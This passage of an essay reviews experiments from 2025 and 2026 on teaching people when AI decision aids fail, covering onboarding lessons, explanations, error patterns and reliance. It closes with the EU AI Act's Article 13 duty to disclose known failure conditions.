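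The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In the first, participants looked for traffic lights in noisy images taken from a driver's point of view. Teaching them the rules beforehand, which the paper calls onboarding, raised their accuracy with the aid by 5.2% compared with no onboarding. All participants had a card describing how well people and the aid performed, so this gain was in addition to any benefit from the card.

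The second task used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects. Onboarding had no effect on performance, and people did worse when they were shown a recommendation to use or ignore the aid without the lesson. The lesson therefore appears to be the part of the method that worked, and only for the traffic lights. Without it, the recommendation is a second aid, and people have no better idea when to trust it than when to trust the first.

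The difference between the tasks may arise because people vary more in what they know than in what they see. Most people will struggle with the same blurred traffic light, but a lawyer and a nurse need help with different questions. A rule that Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm learns from the average person may be wrong for both of them. If so, an organisation should collect the data for step 1 from the people who will use the aid, which would be expensive if they are a small group of specialists.

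All such descriptions also go out of date, because a retrained model may stop making its old errors and start making new ones. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update can make a model more accurate but still harm performance, because users go on trusting it where it used to be right. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with every update, which somebody would have to test and rewrite.

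If software can find the regions where the aid is better than people, it could also assign those cases to the aid automatically. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, calculated that accuracy in one of their experiments would have been 69.5%, rather than the 60.5% participants achieved, if the aid had decided the cases where it strongly favoured one answer and participants had decided the rest. They made this calculation after the experiment, so it needs confirmation on new cases. Assigning cases this way also depends on the aid rarely being wrong when it is confident, and teaching people about failure conditions is most useful when that isn't true.

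### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Chatbots based on large language models make the problem harder, because people ask them about almost anything. A developer can list the classes of bird that an image model confuses, but can't list every question that a chatbot will answer wrongly. She could still name types of content that users should treat with suspicion, such as citations or figures.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people deal with plausible but false answers from such systems. General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. For instance, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. Blanchard and colleagues consider it more promising to tell people where a system tends to fail, but they say that evidence is limited.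 None of the studies reviewed compared how closely people checked riskier and safer types of content within the same experiment.

Blanchard and colleagues' main support for specific information is the experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, but their review overstates its results. The descriptions significantly improved people's handling of the aid's errors in only one of six weak groups, the woodpeckers. Blanchard and colleagues write that the descriptions improved error verification and appropriate reliance across three domains.

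Participants were told about a failure condition in only one of four other recent experiments on how people respond to AI errors. In *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria* (Harris, Capiola and colleagues, 2025), 130 people checked a model that labelled pictures of cats and dogs. All were told that the model could not classify other animals. Half saw errors only on other animals, such as squirrels, and the rest saw errors only on cats and dogs, which the warning did not cover. In each round, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 pictures, five of them mislabelled, and a yellow border marked all five as low-confidence answers.

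People whose model failed on other animals felt they understood better how it worked (3.18 against 2.85 on a five-point scale, p = 0.039). They also corrected errors about half a second faster, but they corrected fewer of them (4.25 out of five, compared with 4.57) and did not report being significantly more willing to rely on the model. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent because the model flagged its errors so dependably, though they add that the difference was small and could be due to chance.

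We can't tell from this experiment whether the warning helped, because everyone received it. It also could add little when a yellow border already marked every error. The result shows that people can feel they understand an aid better while catching fewer of its errors, so a questionnaire about understanding is a poor way to judge an explanation.

Participants in the other three experiments were not told under what conditions the aid fails. Cohen and colleagues compared kinds of help with individual answers. In one experiment, 100 people tried to solve visual puzzles either alone or with an AI that was right on six of ten puzzles. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a written explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the puzzle that influenced the answer, or the AI's probability for each option. Accuracy was 24.6% without the AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it. When the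 AI was wrong, participants found the right answer 16.2% of the time with a written explanation and 37.5% with probabilities, but the differences between the kinds of help fell just short of significance (p = 0.055).

That comparison is also flawed because the written explanations and the probabilities came from different models, whose errors may have differed in difficulty. In a further experiment with 80 people and questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, written explanations by a language model did best. Participants who saw them recovered from just under half of the AI's errors (47.5%), compared with 27.5% for those who saw only its answers. The paper reports the same test statistic for error recovery as for accuracy, which is probably a mistake, so the difference in recovery needs checking.

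An explanation of an answer can expose an error if the reader can follow the argument and find the mistake in it. That may be why explanations were more useful for verbal reasoning than for visual puzzles. But an explanation doesn't identify which questions to examine closely, as a failure condition would. Nobody in these experiments received both, so we don't know whether the two would work better together.

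In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues let 577 people discover an error pattern for themselves. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ordered from simple to complex or the reverse. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on further diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded.

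People who had seen more errors bid less to use the tool, on average 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Using it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to them if they had expected it to succeed as often as before. They therefore undervalued a good tool much more than a bad one, though some may have bid low because they disliked the risk or doubted they could write the necessary instructions.

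Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones (23 cents against 25, p = 0.161). In the experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson, by contrast, errors on easy tasks did more damage to trust and reliance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd error pattern if they can see it, and their participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty. If so, describing an odd pattern might also protect reliance. To test this, an experimenter would have to tell only some participants about the pattern, then compare their bids for the kind of diagram the tool gets wrong with their bids for the kind it gets right.

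People who aren't told when an aid fails may also invent their own rule for when it does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged the prices of used cars with an AI that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some also saw the AI's separate assessment from each source. Seeing the two assessments made participants follow the combined advice more often when the assessments agreed, but made no difference when they disagreed.

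The experimenters set the combined advice to be right 75% of the time whether the two sources agreed or disagreed, so agreement was no reason to trust it more. Participants had good reason to assume otherwise, since independent sources that agree are usually more likely to be right. Mishra and colleagues recommend telling users what disagreement means for the system's reliability. If disagreement predicts errors, this would tell users when the system is more likely to fail, and if it doesn't, they would learn not to treat disagreement as a warning.

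Most of these experiments used members of the public on tasks they had never done. In a wider review, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 of 22 studies used novices and only two used participants with expertise in the subject or in AI. Attempts to improve reliance had a positive effect in seven cases, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six. A hospital that wants to describe an aid's weaknesses to its radiologists therefore has little direct evidence to rely on. Radiologists may know better than novices which scans are hard, but they may also be quicker to dismiss a warning that conflicts with their experience.

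### The duty to disclose in the EU

The European Union's AI Act will require many companies to describe failure conditions, regardless of what the experiments show. Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must give instructions for use to the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The instructions must state the expected level of accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

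Article 13 is much more specific than Article 50, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss and which includes a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. That notice resembles the general warnings that have had little effect in experiments. Article 13 requires something closer to the descriptions in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment.

The duty was due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers.

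The provider's testing limits how useful Article 13 can be. A company that has never compared its model's accuracy on different kinds of cases may not know of any circumstances to report. Because the duty covers "foreseeable" circumstances, the company should not be able to escape it by not looking, but regulators will have to decide how hard they expect companies to look.

The instructions also go to an organisation, and the person who makes the decisions may never see them. The Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and training, but it doesn't prescribe a lesson on the failure conditions in the instructions. None of the experiments with machine-learning aids described here tested such instructions. Participants read one sentence beside the case it concerned or took a short lesson immediately before the task, and both are much easier to use than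 a paragraph in a manual. In DeGuzman's survey, car owners who had read the manual knew little more than those who hadn't, but training based on a manual helped the drivers studied by Carney, Gaspar and Horrey. Deployers may therefore need to turn the instructions into lessons.
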